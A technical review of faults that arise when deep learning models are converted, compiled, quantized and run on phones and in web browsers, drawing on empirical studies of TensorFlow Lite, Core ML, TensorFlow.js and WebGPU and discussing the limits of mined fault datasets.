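Chen and colleagues' rules for selecting faults would include a developer's mistake that mixes up the colours in a picture, but exclude wrong answers caused by a backend computing an operator incorrectly. Liu and colleagues' rules would do the opposite, and Quan and colleagues' rules would include both. Over half of the faults in Quan and colleagues' browser study came from TensorFlow.js itself, so the rules from Chen and colleagues' phone study would have removed most of that dataset. A difference between the two studies' percentages may therefore come entirely from their selection rules, rather than from differences between phones and browsers.

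Chen and colleagues did not apply their rule perfectly in the phone study. Their dataset includes the faulty conversion function in TensorFlow 1.10, which was a framework bug. They may have kept this case because the developer's remedy was to upgrade. Reinstalling the framework or changing its version resolved 30.6% of the conversion faults in the study, and some of those could have been framework bugs too.

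Researchers leave out unresolved reports because, without a confirmed answer, they would have to guess the root cause. But a report may stay unresolved because the fault is hard to diagnose or because nobody else owns the device. *Ekka* (2026), which presents a tool for diagnosing silent errors, found 90 such errors in vLLM and another engine, SGLang, and 20 of them were in issues that were still open. A study limited to closed issues would have missed those 20 errors, or 22%.

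Filtering issues by how much discussion they received can remove even more. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) narrowed 32,373 issues about AI agents to 11,288 relevant bugs, then kept only the 3,037 with enough discussion to analyse.

None of these rules requires anyone to run the same model and input on a second platform, so readers often can't tell whether a fault in the datasets is platform-dependent. Sampling by platform would help, but researchers have tended to sample by software or by model. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), for instance, collected 705 failures that users of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models reported.

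### Why shares of reports are not failure rates

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of times people used the system. Issue trackers record some of the failures but not the successful uses, so they can't supply the second number. They don't record the failures evenly either. For a given fault, the number of reports is roughly

$$\text{affected users} \times P(\text{user notices}) \times P(\text{user reports it, having noticed})$$

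In a hypothetical example, a crash affects 1,000 people, who all notice it, and 5% of them report it, producing 50 reports. A silent fault affects 10,000 people, but only 2% notice it, and 5% of those report it, producing 10 reports. The crash accounts for 83% of the reports even though the silent fault affects ten times as many people. If researchers then remove duplicates, each fault counts once, and the data no longer reflect the difference in the number of affected users.

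Reports of silent faults are less common than reports of explicit failures. In the phone study, 20.1% of faults produced no explicit error or crash. In *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 123 bugs in the part of PyTorch's compiler that turns Python code into a graph. They counted 88 crashes, 28 inconsistent results and 7 timeouts, and remark that explicit failures are easier to detect and report. The counts alone can't show whether silent faults are rare or just unnoticed. Under-reporting seems likely, though, because a user who sees only the phone's answer has no reference output to compare it with. Someone whose conveyor-belt system passes a cracked bottle may never notice the error or trace it to a backend.

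Developers may also report a fault where researchers don't look. Only 2.3% of the faults in the phone study concerned input preparation. Chen and colleagues attribute this low share to developers who treat trouble with camera pictures as an ordinary app problem and don't post it under a deep learning tag.

Faults on old and abandoned devices are probably under-reported too, although none of the four studies measured this. The browser study dropped issues about older versions of TensorFlow.js, which an embedded computer may still be running if its hardware and software have stayed the same for years. A report about a device that maintainers no longer support is unlikely to get the confirmed solution it needs to be included in a dataset. The device's owner may also replace it without filing a report.

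Company records avoid some of these problems. At Microsoft, monitoring software detected about 74% of the incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues studied, without a customer having to complain. But the study covers only severe incidents, and about 74% of them involved a general server error. A server that promptly returns a wrong answer might not set off an alarm.

Interviews can reveal faults that are never reported. Humbatova and colleagues drew 226 of their 375 examples from 20 interviews, which also added 27 lowest-level categories to the 65 they already had. Fourteen interview examples concerned a shortage of training data, a problem that never appeared in the Stack Overflow and GitHub material. The interviewees who were among Stack Overflow's top answerers for these frameworks all said that its questions do not fully represent the problems developers face at work.

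Humbatova and colleagues then surveyed 21 other developers, 13 of whom were the researchers' own contacts. In 13 of 15 categories, at least half of the respondents had encountered the faults. The survey confirms that the faults occur but doesn't measure how often. Although Chen and colleagues planned to interview developers, none of the three deployment studies did, so the studies' taxonomies may have similar gaps.

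### Can other researchers reproduce the results?

Researchers also reuse mined faults as benchmarks for testing tools, but these benchmarks have problems too. In *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024) examined five benchmarks containing 490 faults, 305 of which were suitable for their analysis. They checked whether the faulty code, the fix and the training data matched the original report, and whether the training data was realistic. Only 47 of the 305 faults (15.4%) passed all four checks. After relaxing the data requirements for one type of fault, they tried to reproduce 90 faults and succeeded with 49.

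These faults arose while models were being built, so the percentages don't apply to deployment faults. Deployment faults may well be harder to reproduce, because doing so can require a particular phone with a particular driver.

The nearest thing to a replication of a deployment taxonomy is *AutoEmpirical* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave Quan and colleagues' material to five language models, which did in about two hours what normally takes people weeks. When the models picked out fault reports from a set of 500 issues, about 70% of their picks were correct. But half of those issues were faults, compared with 18% of the original 3,859. With the same error rates, only about a third of the picks from the original collection would be correct.

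The models then classified all 684 fault reports using the original categories. They matched the researchers' labels about half the time, and the best model matched 49% of the root-cause labels. The models had access to the reports but not the code, which often contains the root cause. Newer models with access to the code might do considerably better.

Yu and colleagues treated the original labels as correct, which seriously limits their study as a replication. When they disagreed, either the model or the label could have been wrong. The original raters reached a κ of only 39% in their first round, so unclear categories may explain some of the models' errors. A second team of people labelling the same reports would be a better test, but no such study seems to exist for any of the three deployment taxonomies.

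### Language models as raters

Researchers now use language models to do some of the labelling. For their compiler study, Yuan, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 summarise each bug report in a fixed template. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 then helped group the bugs by root cause, and two of the researchers reviewed every label. Human review is safer than accepting the models' output unchecked, but it differs from two people labelling independently, because both reviewers start from the same suggestion and may be inclined to accept it if it seems plausible.

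How well language models annotate depends on the task. *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?* (2024) tested six models on ten tasks, and on some of them the models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. *From Brittle to Robust* (2026) reports moderate or better agreement on six of those tasks, and notes that performance fell sharply on tasks that needed a lot of context. Finding the root cause of a deployment fault probably needs a lot of context too.

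The 2024 study suggests using agreement between models to judge whether a task suits them. *LabelMate* (2026) calculates kappa between models for 13,210 issue reports and 275 possible labels. Percentage agreement would be almost useless here. In one set-up each report received about three labels, so two models choosing at random would agree on about 98% of the yes-or-no decisions. Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for mistakes the models share, which are a real possibility when they have learned from much of the same text. To detect shared mistakes, people would need to label a sample of the reports before seeing the models' labels.

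## What goes wrong when a model is converted, compiled and put on a phone?

In June 2020, Chen and colleagues collected 304 faults from developers who used TensorFlow Lite and Core ML, and sorted each fault by the stage at which its symptom appeared. Their collection is probably still the fullest record of what goes wrong on phones.

| Stage | Faults | Share | Most common symptom |
| --- | ---: | ---: | --- |
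| Conversion | 147 | 48.4% | Unsupported operator |
| Integration into the app | 38 | 12.5% | Missing library or other dependency |
| Data preparation | 7 | 2.3% | None stood out |
| Inference | 110 | 36.2% | Unexpected result |
| Model update | 2 | 0.7% | None stood out |

Model update here means retraining the model on the phone itself, which few frameworks supported at the time.

These percentages are out of date because they count developers' questions about tools from 2020 and earlier, but the mechanisms behind the faults have lasted longer. The table also shows only where each fault became visible. For instance, the faulty function in TensorFlow 1.10 caused a fault during conversion, but the developer noticed it at inference.

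### Missing operators and mismatched shapes

In 31.3% of the conversion faults, the model used an operator that TensorFlow Lite or Core ML did not support. Both were newer than the training frameworks and had fewer operators, and some developers had written custom operators. Unsupported operators accounted for 18% of the TensorFlow Lite reports and 10% of the Core ML reports.

Developers fixed more than a third of these faults by switching to another version of the framework, usually a newer one with more operators. Others replaced the operator with a supported one, deleted it if the model didn't need it, or moved that step from the model into the app's code. Once a step is moved, the model file no longer contains the whole calculation, so testing the file alone will miss any mistake in that step.

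A further 23.1% of the conversion faults concerned tensors, the arrays of numbers that pass between operators. Developers often have to give the converter the names and shapes of the model's input and output tensors. For example, the input of ResNet-18 has the shape 1 × 3 × 224 × 224, for one picture, three colour channels, 224 rows and 224 columns. People who download a model may not know these details. One developer downloaded an object detection model from GitHub and specified an input tensor that the model did not contain.

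Another developer had trained a classifier with a single output, the probability of label "1". When she converted it for Core ML, she listed two labels, so the converter required two outputs and stopped with an error. She changed the model to produce one output per label. Changes to the original model resolved 13.6% of the conversion faults and 11.2% of all faults in the study. After such a change, the developer should repeat the accuracy measurements before using the changed model as the reference implementation, because the earlier ones were made on a different model.

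### Loading the model and using the graphics processor

About a third of the integration faults were ordinary build problems, such as a library that would not download. In another 36.8%, the framework or the model failed to load. A further 21.1% were failures of the GPU delegate, the TensorFlow Lite component that passes operators to the graphics processor.

One model failed on the GPU because it included steps for preparing the input and interpreting the output, which the GPU could not perform. The developer converted the model again without those steps, by choosing a later starting point and an earlier end point. The app's code then had to perform them, so they were again outside the model file.

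A Core ML case comes close to a pure platform-dependent fault. An app stopped with an error message that the input sequence was too long. In fact, one operator needed more memory than the GPU could provide. When the developer set Core ML to use only the CPU, the same model accepted the same input on the same phone.

### Wrong answers without an error

At inference, 26.4% of the faults produced an explicit error about the shape or type of the data, and 25.5% affected memory or speed. The largest group, 39 faults (35.5%), gave an unexpected result without any error. Some apps gave different results from the original model, some gave the same result for every input, and some gave different results for the same input.

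Developers fixed 48.7% of these unexpected results by correcting the code that prepares the input or interprets the output. The converter does not carry this code over to the app. A runtime can check that the input array has the right shape and number type, but this check would not catch, for example, pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 when the model expects −1 to 1.

Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues (2023) point out in *FetaFix* that a converted model can accept images of the wrong size without any warning.

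Counting faults by how they were fixed shows that these mistakes are more common than the stage percentages suggest. The table lists only 7 faults under data preparation, but developers fixed 23.6% of the inference faults, or about 26 more, by correcting input or output handling. A developer who read only the stage percentages would spend too little effort on this code.

Current tools still leave room for the same mistake. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, converted five public models with four current toolchains, and notes that LiteRT's standard 8-bit recipe returns its outputs as whole-number codes. The app has to turn each code back into a value:

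$$\text{value} = \text{scale} \times (\text{code} - \text{zero point})$$

If the scale is 1/256 and the zero point is −128, a code of 1 means a probability of 129/256, or about 50%. If the app reads the code as the probability, it gets 1, or complete certainty. The highest code still belongs to the most likely label, so a test that checks only the top label passes. But an app that should act only above 90% acts at about 50%.

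Error messages can also be misleading. One Android developer in Chen and colleagues' study had a model with a single input, a table of 1 row and 15 columns. The runtime's function takes a list of inputs, but she passed the table itself. Java allows this because it treats a table as a list of rows. The app then reported a failure to prepare memory, although there was no shortage of memory. Putting the table in a list fixed the error.

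### When the fix is another version

Reinstalling the framework or changing its version fixed 30.6% of the conversion faults, including some where nobody had suspected the version. One developer got an error message about a shape having four dimensions instead of three. Everyone who replied told the developer to correct the input's shape, which did not help, but upgrading TensorFlow fixed the error.

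An upgrade can change operators that were working in a system that has already been tested, because it replaces the whole converter and often the runtime too. Suppose the company with the conveyor belt has tested its model on 10,000 bottles and then upgrades to obtain one missing operator. Its test results come from the old software, but it could run the same bottles through the new software to check whether they still hold. A phone app that uses the copy of LiteRT in Google Play services may even get a new runtime without the developer releasing anything.

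The meaning of an operator can change between software versions. *Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues, 2023) reports that by 2023 ONNX had been through 18 versions of its operator list, with 149 additions and 217 updates. *Effective Random Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2023) traces one bug in TVM, an open-source compiler for deep learning models, to a definition of the operator Squeeze that differed between versions. Still, upgrades often change nothing that matters. When Rane moved from PyTorch 2.11 to 2.14, all five models gave the same top answer for every input.

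Jajal and colleagues also tested whether larger ONNX releases led to more converter failures and found only a weak correlation (0.34), so there is little evidence that upgrades are especially dangerous. Staying on the old version isn't automatically safer, because its known faults remain.

### How a converter can produce a valid but wrong model

When a converter crashes, the developer at least knows to look for another route. Jajal and colleagues studied 200 resolved reports about the PyTorch and TensorFlow converters for ONNX. In 56% of them the converter crashed, but in 33% it produced a wrong model, meaning a valid ONNX file that computes something different from the original.

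Most of the failures (74%) occurred while the converter was replacing the framework's operators with ONNX operators. There isn't always a direct equivalent. PyTorch's max operator, for example, can return both the largest value in each row and its position, which takes two separate operators in ONNX. The converter also has to tell the new operators which direction to search in. For an invented example, take this table:

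$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 5 \\ 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The largest values in the rows are 5 and 3, and the largest values in the columns are 2 and 5. If the converter confused rows with columns, the output would still be a list of two numbers, and the file would load and run normally. Louloudakis and colleagues describe a similar problem in which tensors have the right shape but the wrong internal structure.

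Mistakes about types caused 30 of the 65 wrong models in Jajal and colleagues' sample. A type determines how the program treats a number, for instance as a whole number or a fraction. If a converter labels both numbers in a division as whole numbers, 7 ÷ 2 can become 3 instead of 3.5.

Estimates of how often conversion goes wrong vary widely. *Fault Localization for Buggy Deep Learning Framework Conversions in Image Recognition* (2023) reports that for some converted image classifiers, up to 100% of the labels differed from the original's. Of the 36 conversions in *FetaFix*, which moved three such classifiers between four frameworks, 11 failed outright and 15 changed some labels. Jajal and colleagues found far fewer problems when they put 1,761 real models through two converters. Of the 2,593 conversions that then ran in ONNX Runtime, only 20 (less than 1%) gave a different output.

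The same researchers also generated thousands of artificial models with unusual combinations of operators. Of the 1,244 that ran after conversion, 320 (26%) gave a different output. This probably overstates the number of faults, because the researchers allowed a difference of only 0.0000001. In the 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers just above 1 are slightly further apart than that, so rounding alone could exceed the limit. The test was also easier for the real models in one respect, because they ran on example inputs from their owners, while each artificial model ran on 100 random inputs.

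No single operator explained the differences, but 312 of the 320 artificial models contained a sequence of operators that also appeared in another failing model and never in a correct one. The converters' own tests covered hardly any of these sequences. Developers can therefore reasonably expect the right answers from a popular model converted unchanged, but should check an unusual network of their own design much more carefully.

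### How an optimization can change a model's meaning

Each rule by which an optimizer or compiler rewrites the graph of operators is called a pass. A common one fuses a convolution with batch normalization, which rescales the convolution's output. For a single weight $w$ and a constant $b$, the two steps are

$$y = wx + b, \qquad z = \gamma\,\frac{y-\mu}{s} + \beta$$

After training, $\mu$, $s$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are all fixed, so the optimizer can combine them in advance with the weight and the constant:

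$$z = \left(\frac{\gamma w}{s}\right)x + \left(\frac{\gamma (b-\mu)}{s} + \beta\right)$$

With $w=2$, $b=1$, $\mu=3$, $s=2$, $\gamma=4$ and $\beta=0.5$, the separate steps turn an input of 5 into $y=11$ and then $z=16.5$. The fused version is $4x - 3.5$, which also gives 16.5. But if the pass omits the constant $b$, the fused version becomes $4x - 5.5$ and gives 14.5. Fusion can also cause a fault if a third operator elsewhere in the model uses $y$. The fused operator no longer produces $y$, and a faulty pass might connect the third operator to $z$, so that it receives 16.5 instead of 11.

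Louloudakis and Rajan (2025), in *OODTE*, tested the official ONNX Optimizer on 130 well-known models. It crashed or produced an invalid file for 12 of them, and the outputs of 34 differed after optimization. The differences affected 30% of the classifiers, while text models were mostly unaffected. The researchers compared the ranking of several labels as well as the top one, so a difference does not always mean that the model's top answer changed. They traced the problems to 15 bugs, including references to the wrong values, and 14 of these were previously unknown.

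Some optimizations rely on mathematical facts that hold only approximately in computer arithmetic. For example, softmax, a standard last step in classifiers, turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* (2026) describes a case in which PyTorch's compiler replaced such a sum with the constant 1, and the next step rounded it down to a whole number. In the uncompiled program, rounding errors can leave the sum at 0.9999999, which rounds down to 0, but the compiled program always gives 1. Although 1 is the right answer in exact arithmetic, a developer who tested the uncompiled program would ship one that behaves differently.

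Compilers also rearrange data in memory to suit the hardware, which can cause bugs if later steps don't follow the new arrangement. *NNSmith* (2022) reports seven such bugs in TVM, involving operators that change a tensor's shape, for instance by slicing it.

The mix of crashes and wrong results has changed little over the years. In 2021, Shen and colleagues studied bugs in the compilers TVM, Glow and nGraph. They found that crashes and wrong code were the most common symptoms and that the stage that rewrites the model's graph had the most bugs, according to Zhang and Jiang's summary in *Deep Learning Library Testing* (2024). Jajal and colleagues report that 28% of 359 bugs in the part of these compilers that reads in a model produced wrong results. The share was 24% of the 72 bugs in *NNSmith* and, in two sets from 2026, 23% of Yuan and colleagues' 123 PyTorch compiler bugs and 40% of the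 25 bugs in the pattern-guided study. The last figure is the least certain because the sample is small. Users reported some of these bugs and testing tools found others, but in every set at least a fifth produced wrong results without crashing.

Optimizations remain a major source of faults. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) reports 42 new bugs in TVM and ONNX Runtime, 30 of them in optimizations, though its tool was designed to target optimizations. Many of these faults also depend on the platform. Four of the six ONNX Runtime bugs in the pattern-guided study were in passes that apply only to NVIDIA GPUs, so a test on a CPU would have missed them. Compiler faults affect large companies too. In 2025, one on Google's TPU chips affected Anthropic's language models.

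The compiler can also introduce faults before optimization, when it works out what the Python code does. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the compiler ignored a programmer's definition of when two objects are equal and used Python's default comparison, so the compiled program gave a different result. PyTorch's compiler also stores compiled code with conditions for reusing it, such as the shape of the input. If a condition is missing, the program may run stored code on an input for which that code is not valid. Errors in handling these conditions accounted for 19 of the 123 bugs.

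### Quantization settings

Only 6 of the 147 conversion faults in Chen and colleagues' study were visible quantization problems, such as a model that didn't shrink as expected. Bad quantization settings more often show up later as worse predictions. The developer who ran into the TensorFlow 1.10 fault had also quantized her model, so she couldn't tell whether quantization or a bug had made its predictions worse.

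Rane's results show how much the settings still matter. The table compares four image classifiers on a test set of 7,854 pictures, before and after 8-bit quantization with each runtime's documented method.

| Model | ExecuTorch: answers changed | ExecuTorch: accuracy (points) | LiteRT: answers changed | LiteRT: accuracy (points) |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| MobileNetV3 Large | 10.2% | −2.6 | 10.7% | −2.8 |
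| EfficientNet B0 | 17.0% | −9.3 | 17.4% | −9.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 2.5% | −0.5 | 2.4% | −0.4 |
| DeiT tiny | did not load | – | 3.7% | −0.1 |

The two most affected models are small networks of the kind developers choose for phones. Any accuracy check would reveal the loss for EfficientNet, but the changes to ResNet-50 are easier to overlook. In a typical case, the original model labelled a picture a golden retriever, with a probability of 0.14 against 0.12 for a cocker spaniel. After quantization with LiteRT, the probabilities were 0.16 for the cocker spaniel and 0.12 for the golden retriever.

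The choice of converter can matter more than the choice of model. Converting EfficientNet with the documented 8-bit method of TensorRT, NVIDIA's runtime for its own GPUs, changed 98.1% of the model's answers. All four converters started from the same weights, so a developer who finds that a model tolerates quantization on one runtime can't assume it will on another.

The sample pictures used to set the number ranges also affect the model's output. Rane quantized each model twice with the same tool and settings but a different set of 256 pictures each time. The two LiteRT copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 1.6% of the test pictures, and the two copies of EfficientNet on 12.3%. The sample is therefore part of the configuration, and a company that repeats the conversion with new pictures has in effect made a new model.

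Rane expects that using more sample pictures or leaving some layers unquantized would reduce the number of changed answers. Finding the right layers may take some work, because in tests with ONNX Runtime, returning any single type of operator to 32-bit numbers repaired at most 61% of the changed answers.

### What newer runtimes have fixed

In Rane's tests of current converters, all 34 conversions that kept full 32-bit arithmetic (no quantization) gave the same top answer as PyTorch on every input. Of these, 14 used ExecuTorch or LiteRT. The image models' top answers did not change on any of 7,854 pictures, so the true rate of changed answers is probably below 0.04%. In *FetaFix*, by contrast, 15 of 36 conversions changed labels, although the models and tools were different.

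These results don't show that conversion is now safe on phones. Rane ran the phone runtimes on an ordinary PC processor, so the results don't cover phones' GPUs and NPUs. The models were also popular ones that converters already handled well in Jajal and colleagues' tests. Finally, Rane gave every runtime the same prepared inputs, which excluded the input mistakes that caused many silent faults in the phone study.

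Some causes of the faults seen in 2020 have disappeared or matter less now. Developers can convert a PyTorch model directly for ExecuTorch or LiteRT, without the intermediate formats that created more chances for error in earlier tools. ExecuTorch's short list of core operators gives backend developers a fixed set to support. Confusion between TensorFlow 1 and 2, which caused several of the old faults, should also be rarer.

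Unsupported operators still prevent some conversions. Version 9.0 of Apple's conversion tool could not handle two operators in DistilBERT, a small language model, so Rane could not make a Core ML version. A successful export still does not show that a model will run. ExecuTorch 1.2 exported the 8-bit version of DeiT without an error, but its CPU backend could not load the result. The same happened with DistilBERT under one of LiteRT's 8-bit methods. A third defect, in ExecuTorch's quantization tool, had been fixed in the development version but not in the release that Rane used, so the remedy was again to change versions.

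The way GPU failures appear may have changed more than how often they happen. Because LiteRT can fall back to the CPU, some failures that used to cause crashes now cause slower performance instead. The user still gets an answer, but from a different backend than the one the developer may have tested.

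## What goes wrong when a model runs in a web browser?

A company that puts its classifier on a web page sends every visitor the same JavaScript and model file. Quan and colleagues call such applications platform-agnostic because they run in any major browser on phones and desktop computers. But the model still depends on the visitor's browser, graphics interface, driver and chip, none of which the company chooses.

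A web page may run on many combinations of browser, operating system, graphics driver and chip. *What Browsers Do in the Shaders* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes the layers beneath WebGPU, the newer browser interface to the graphics processor. Chrome and related browsers pass WebGPU commands to a library called Dawn, Firefox uses one called wgpu, and Safari uses Apple's own software. Each translates the commands for one of the operating system's graphics interfaces (Direct3D 12, Metal or Vulkan), and a driver turns the result into instructions for the chip. Santos-Grueiro was studying privacy and had volunteers' browsers run small WebGPU programs to see whether a website could tell the machines apart. All 1,095 completed records were different. Some measurements change between visits on the same machine, so this doesn't mean there were 1,095 different platforms. But a company that tests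 its page in three browsers on two laptops still covers very little of the variety.

### How a browser executes an operator

Suppose the model has to multiply two matrices. Each number in the result is a sum of products:

$$c_{ij} = \sum_k a_{ik}\, b_{kj}$$

WebGL is an interface for drawing and has no command for matrix arithmetic. TensorFlow.js therefore stores each matrix as a texture, which is normally an image, and has the graphics processor draw a new image that contains the results. According to TensorFlow's *platform environment* guide, the program gets its result tensor back before the calculation is complete. A failure on the graphics processor may therefore appear several steps later.

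The WebAssembly backend runs compiled code on the CPU, looping through the rows and columns. It is faster than plain JavaScript, and a faulty graphics driver shouldn't affect its results.

WebGPU lets a web page use the graphics processor for general calculation without expressing the work as drawing. To multiply matrices, a program cuts them into tiles, and groups of threads load each tile into fast shared memory and add up their parts of the sums. The browser compiles these programs on the visitor's machine. *Llamas on the Web* (Levine, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents LlamaWeb, a WebGPU backend for llama.cpp that generates different code for different devices. On some chips, small sets of threads can exchange numbers directly, so LlamaWeb combines their partial sums that way. On others, it combines them through shared memory. Two visitors to the same page can therefore run different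 code that adds the same numbers in a different order.

### What the browser faults looked like

Quan and colleagues sorted their 700 faults, all from TensorFlow.js and software built on it, into five groups of symptoms.

| Symptom | Faults | Share | Example |
| --- | ---: | ---: | --- |
| Crash | 318 | 45.4% | The program uses a function that does not exist |
| Build or initialization failure | 141 | 20.1% | A backend does not start |
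| Poor performance | 117 | 16.7% | The browser stops responding |
| Incorrect functionality | 111 | 15.9% | Two backends give different results |
| Documentation error | 13 | 1.9% | A tutorial contains wrong instructions |

Nearly half of the crashes (154) occurred because a function, variable or training setting was missing. Another quarter involved the browser or device directly, or a failed attempt to fetch a model or data file. Browsers give a page less access to files on the visitor's disk than an ordinary program has, so code that loads a model on a developer's server may fail in a browser. In 51 of the build and initialization failures, TensorFlow.js had installed correctly but one of its backends failed to start.

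The 111 cases of incorrect functionality include 38 in which results differed between backends, platforms or devices. These 38 are the closest match in the dataset to silent platform-dependent faults and make up 5.4% of all its cases. Another 28 cases concerned poor accuracy, 9 produced outputs such as infinity, and 36 fitted no common pattern. Poor accuracy may not be related to the platform. For example, one face detector reported a face when the camera was pointed at a hand or a phone, and it might well have done the same on a server.

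Quan and colleagues put some wrong answers in categories other than "incorrect functionality". For example, one face recognition program kept changing its result while the person in front of the camera stayed still, and they classified this kind of instability as poor performance. A count of how often TensorFlow.js gave wrong answers therefore has to include faults from other categories.

### An Intel chip, the Opera browser and a memory leak

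Programming errors caused 357 of the faults, configuration or dependency problems caused 116, the execution environment caused 94, and problems with the data or model caused 87. The cause of the other 46 remained unknown.

Quan and colleagues attribute 94 faults to the execution environment, meaning hardware or software that TensorFlow.js did not support properly. Of these, 41 involved devices, 28 involved browsers, and 14 involved frameworks such as React Native, which developers use to build one app for several operating systems. The remaining 11 came from the limits of WebGL. Quan and colleagues give this number as 14 in another passage, but only 11 fits the total.

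One of the device faults caused a face recognition library to give abnormal results on computers with Intel HD Graphics. A developer with a different graphics chip could have tested the same page thoroughly without seeing anything wrong. A visitor with the Intel chip would have seen an odd result but had no error message to report.

One application worked in Chrome and Edge but failed in Opera because of how TensorFlow.js checks whether it is on a mobile device. The check relied on an object called *window*, which did not exist when the code ran in a web worker, a background thread, in Opera. The failed check caused the application to fail, although nothing was wrong with the model or the arithmetic. TensorFlow.js's developers added a second way to identify mobile devices. Quan and colleagues classify the fault as a programming error, one of 20 in which the code did not handle a particular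 environment properly.

The third case is a memory leak. JavaScript normally frees memory that a program no longer needs, but browsers do not automatically free the textures in which the WebGL backend stores tensors, so the programmer has to release them. An operator that breaks sound into its frequencies left some intermediate tensors in memory each time it ran. It used complex numbers, and TensorFlow.js could not release their two components if other parts of the program had dropped references to them in the wrong order. A page that processes sound continuously would use more and more memory, but a short test might end before the problem appeared.

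TensorFlow.js itself caused 389 of the 700 faults, including 185 in its backends. Of those 185, 141 were in backends specific to JavaScript (68 in WebGL, 52 in WebAssembly, and 21 in WebGPU and the plain JavaScript backend combined) and 44 were in native backends. Quan and colleagues conclude that the JavaScript backends are more fragile than the native ones, but the counts alone can't support that because developers may use the JavaScript backends more. The WebGL figure also matters less for pages that move to LiteRT.js, which has no WebGL backend.

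### How many of these faults depend on the platform?

Quan and colleagues attribute 220 faults (31%) to causes specific to JavaScript systems. A narrower count, of faults that probably depend on the platform, gives 142 (20%): the 94 environment faults, the 20 programming errors like the one in Opera, and 28 misconfigurations in software meant for several environments. In one such misconfiguration, a project's settings for its browser version did not exclude a module called "os".

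| Root cause | Faults | In the 220 | In the 142 |
| --- | ---: | :---: | :---: |
| Device incompatibility | 41 | Yes | Yes |
| Browser incompatibility | 28 | Yes | Yes |
| App framework incompatibility | 14 | Yes | Yes |
| WebGL limits | 11 | Yes | Yes |
| Misconfiguration for several environments | 28 | Yes | Yes |
| Code that handles an environment badly | 20 | No | Yes |
| Library incompatible with the TensorFlow.js version | 43 | Yes | No |
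| Inaccessible data or model | 55 | Yes | No |

The two totals differ because they answer different questions. A library that needs an older version of TensorFlow.js has a problem peculiar to JavaScript systems, but it fails in Chrome and Safari alike. Likewise, a model file in the wrong folder is missing for every visitor. (Some of the 55 inaccessible files would load in Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, so a developer who supports both might count those too.)

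The narrow count may well be too low. It leaves out 46 missing-operator faults, although one of these involved an operator missing specifically from the WebAssembly backend. It also leaves out 21 inconsistencies between TensorFlow.js modules and 24 memory errors, most of which probably affected only WebGL. If all 91 faults depended on the platform, the total would be 233, a third of the dataset.

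The fixes provide a partial check. Developers resolved 39 faults by changing the device or browser and 31 by changing the backend, so at least 70 problems went away on another platform. A company that runs a model on its web page can switch all its visitors to another backend, but it can't choose their devices or browsers. A fault that a developer avoided by switching to Chrome is still there for visitors who use Opera.

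### Why were there so few conversion faults?

Conversion caused the fewest faults of any stage in the browser study, but 48.4% of the faults in the phone study by Chen and colleagues. Quan and colleagues give two reasons for this difference. Phone apps mostly use models trained on servers, which developers must convert, while JavaScript developers can train a model directly in the browser or in Node.js. TensorFlow.js also has many backends, so more faults occur during setup.

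Conversion may also make up a smaller share of the browser study's total because the two studies used different selection rules. The browser study included training faults and framework bugs, which the phone study left out, and these would lower conversion's share even if browser developers had just as much trouble with it as phone developers.

This effect is too small to explain the gap. Inference and environment integration account for 71.28% of the browser faults, or 499, which leaves 201 for the other four stages. Since conversion had the fewest, it can't have had more than 50. Now suppose that none of those 50 was a framework bug, and remove all 389 faults that TensorFlow.js caused:

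$$\frac{50}{700-389} \approx 16\%$$

Removing the training faults as well could raise the share to about 19% at most, which is still far below 48.4%.

The difference could still come from where the researchers collected their data. Over 40% of the browser issues came from libraries, some of which supply trained models, so their users may never have run a converter. The browser study also accepted only repositories written mainly in HTML, JavaScript or TypeScript, which would exclude a separate conversion project in Python. The phone study drew partly on Stack Overflow, where developers who have trouble with a converter are likely to ask for help. The explanation about training is plausible but unproven, and testing it would require counting how many of the JavaScript projects trained their own models.

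### Wrong results from TensorFlow.js after 2022

In *Mutation-Based Deep Learning Framework Testing Method in JavaScript Environment*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for faults by generating models and inputs instead of reading fault reports. Their tool found 21 crashes in TensorFlow.js, 12 of which its developers had confirmed, and 126 cases of inconsistent or non-numerical results.

One cause of faults was the way TensorFlow.js saves memory. Browser caches usually hold less than 100 MB, but VGG, an older image classifier, has about 140 million weights, which take up more than 500 MB as 32-bit numbers. TensorFlow.js therefore reuses a loaded tensor if the next one is identical. But it sometimes treated two tensors as identical when only their dimensions matched. If two layers had weights of the same shape, the second could end up with the first one's weights. The program might then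 crash, or keep running and give a wrong answer.

The crashes are stronger evidence of defects than the 126 other cases. Zou and colleagues list precision and randomness among the causes of those cases, so some may be ordinary rounding differences.

### What conformance tests check

Browser makers share a set of tests for WebGPU, the Conformance Test Suite, which checks whether a browser follows the specification. *Dynamic Conformance Testing of WebGPU Through Specification-Driven Mutation* (Samdaliri, Yao and Jayarajah, 2026) used a copy from April 2025 with 3,411 tests. One of them checks that the browser refuses to write to a block of memory the program has already destroyed. Google credits the suite with exposing bugs in graphics drivers as well as in browsers.

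Each test in the suite covers a narrow requirement in a fixed sequence of steps, so the suite does not systematically explore longer combinations. Samdaliri and colleagues built LANTERN, a tool that alters the tests according to rules in the specification. One rule requires certain rows of image data to occupy a multiple of 256 bytes. LANTERN can change a value to satisfy such a rule or deliberately break it.

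The altered tests exposed three reproducible bugs in Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, including one that corrupted memory. The tests ran in a version of Chromium that reports memory errors. One test set off a chain of 118 nested function calls that ended in a crash in the code that selects fonts, which is separate from the code that multiplies matrices.

These results concern crashes and security. A memory error could in principle alter a model's numbers, but the researchers looked only for crashes and memory error reports. Passing conformance tests is useful evidence that a browser handles individual WebGPU commands correctly, but a company still has to compare the whole model's outputs with those of the reference implementation.

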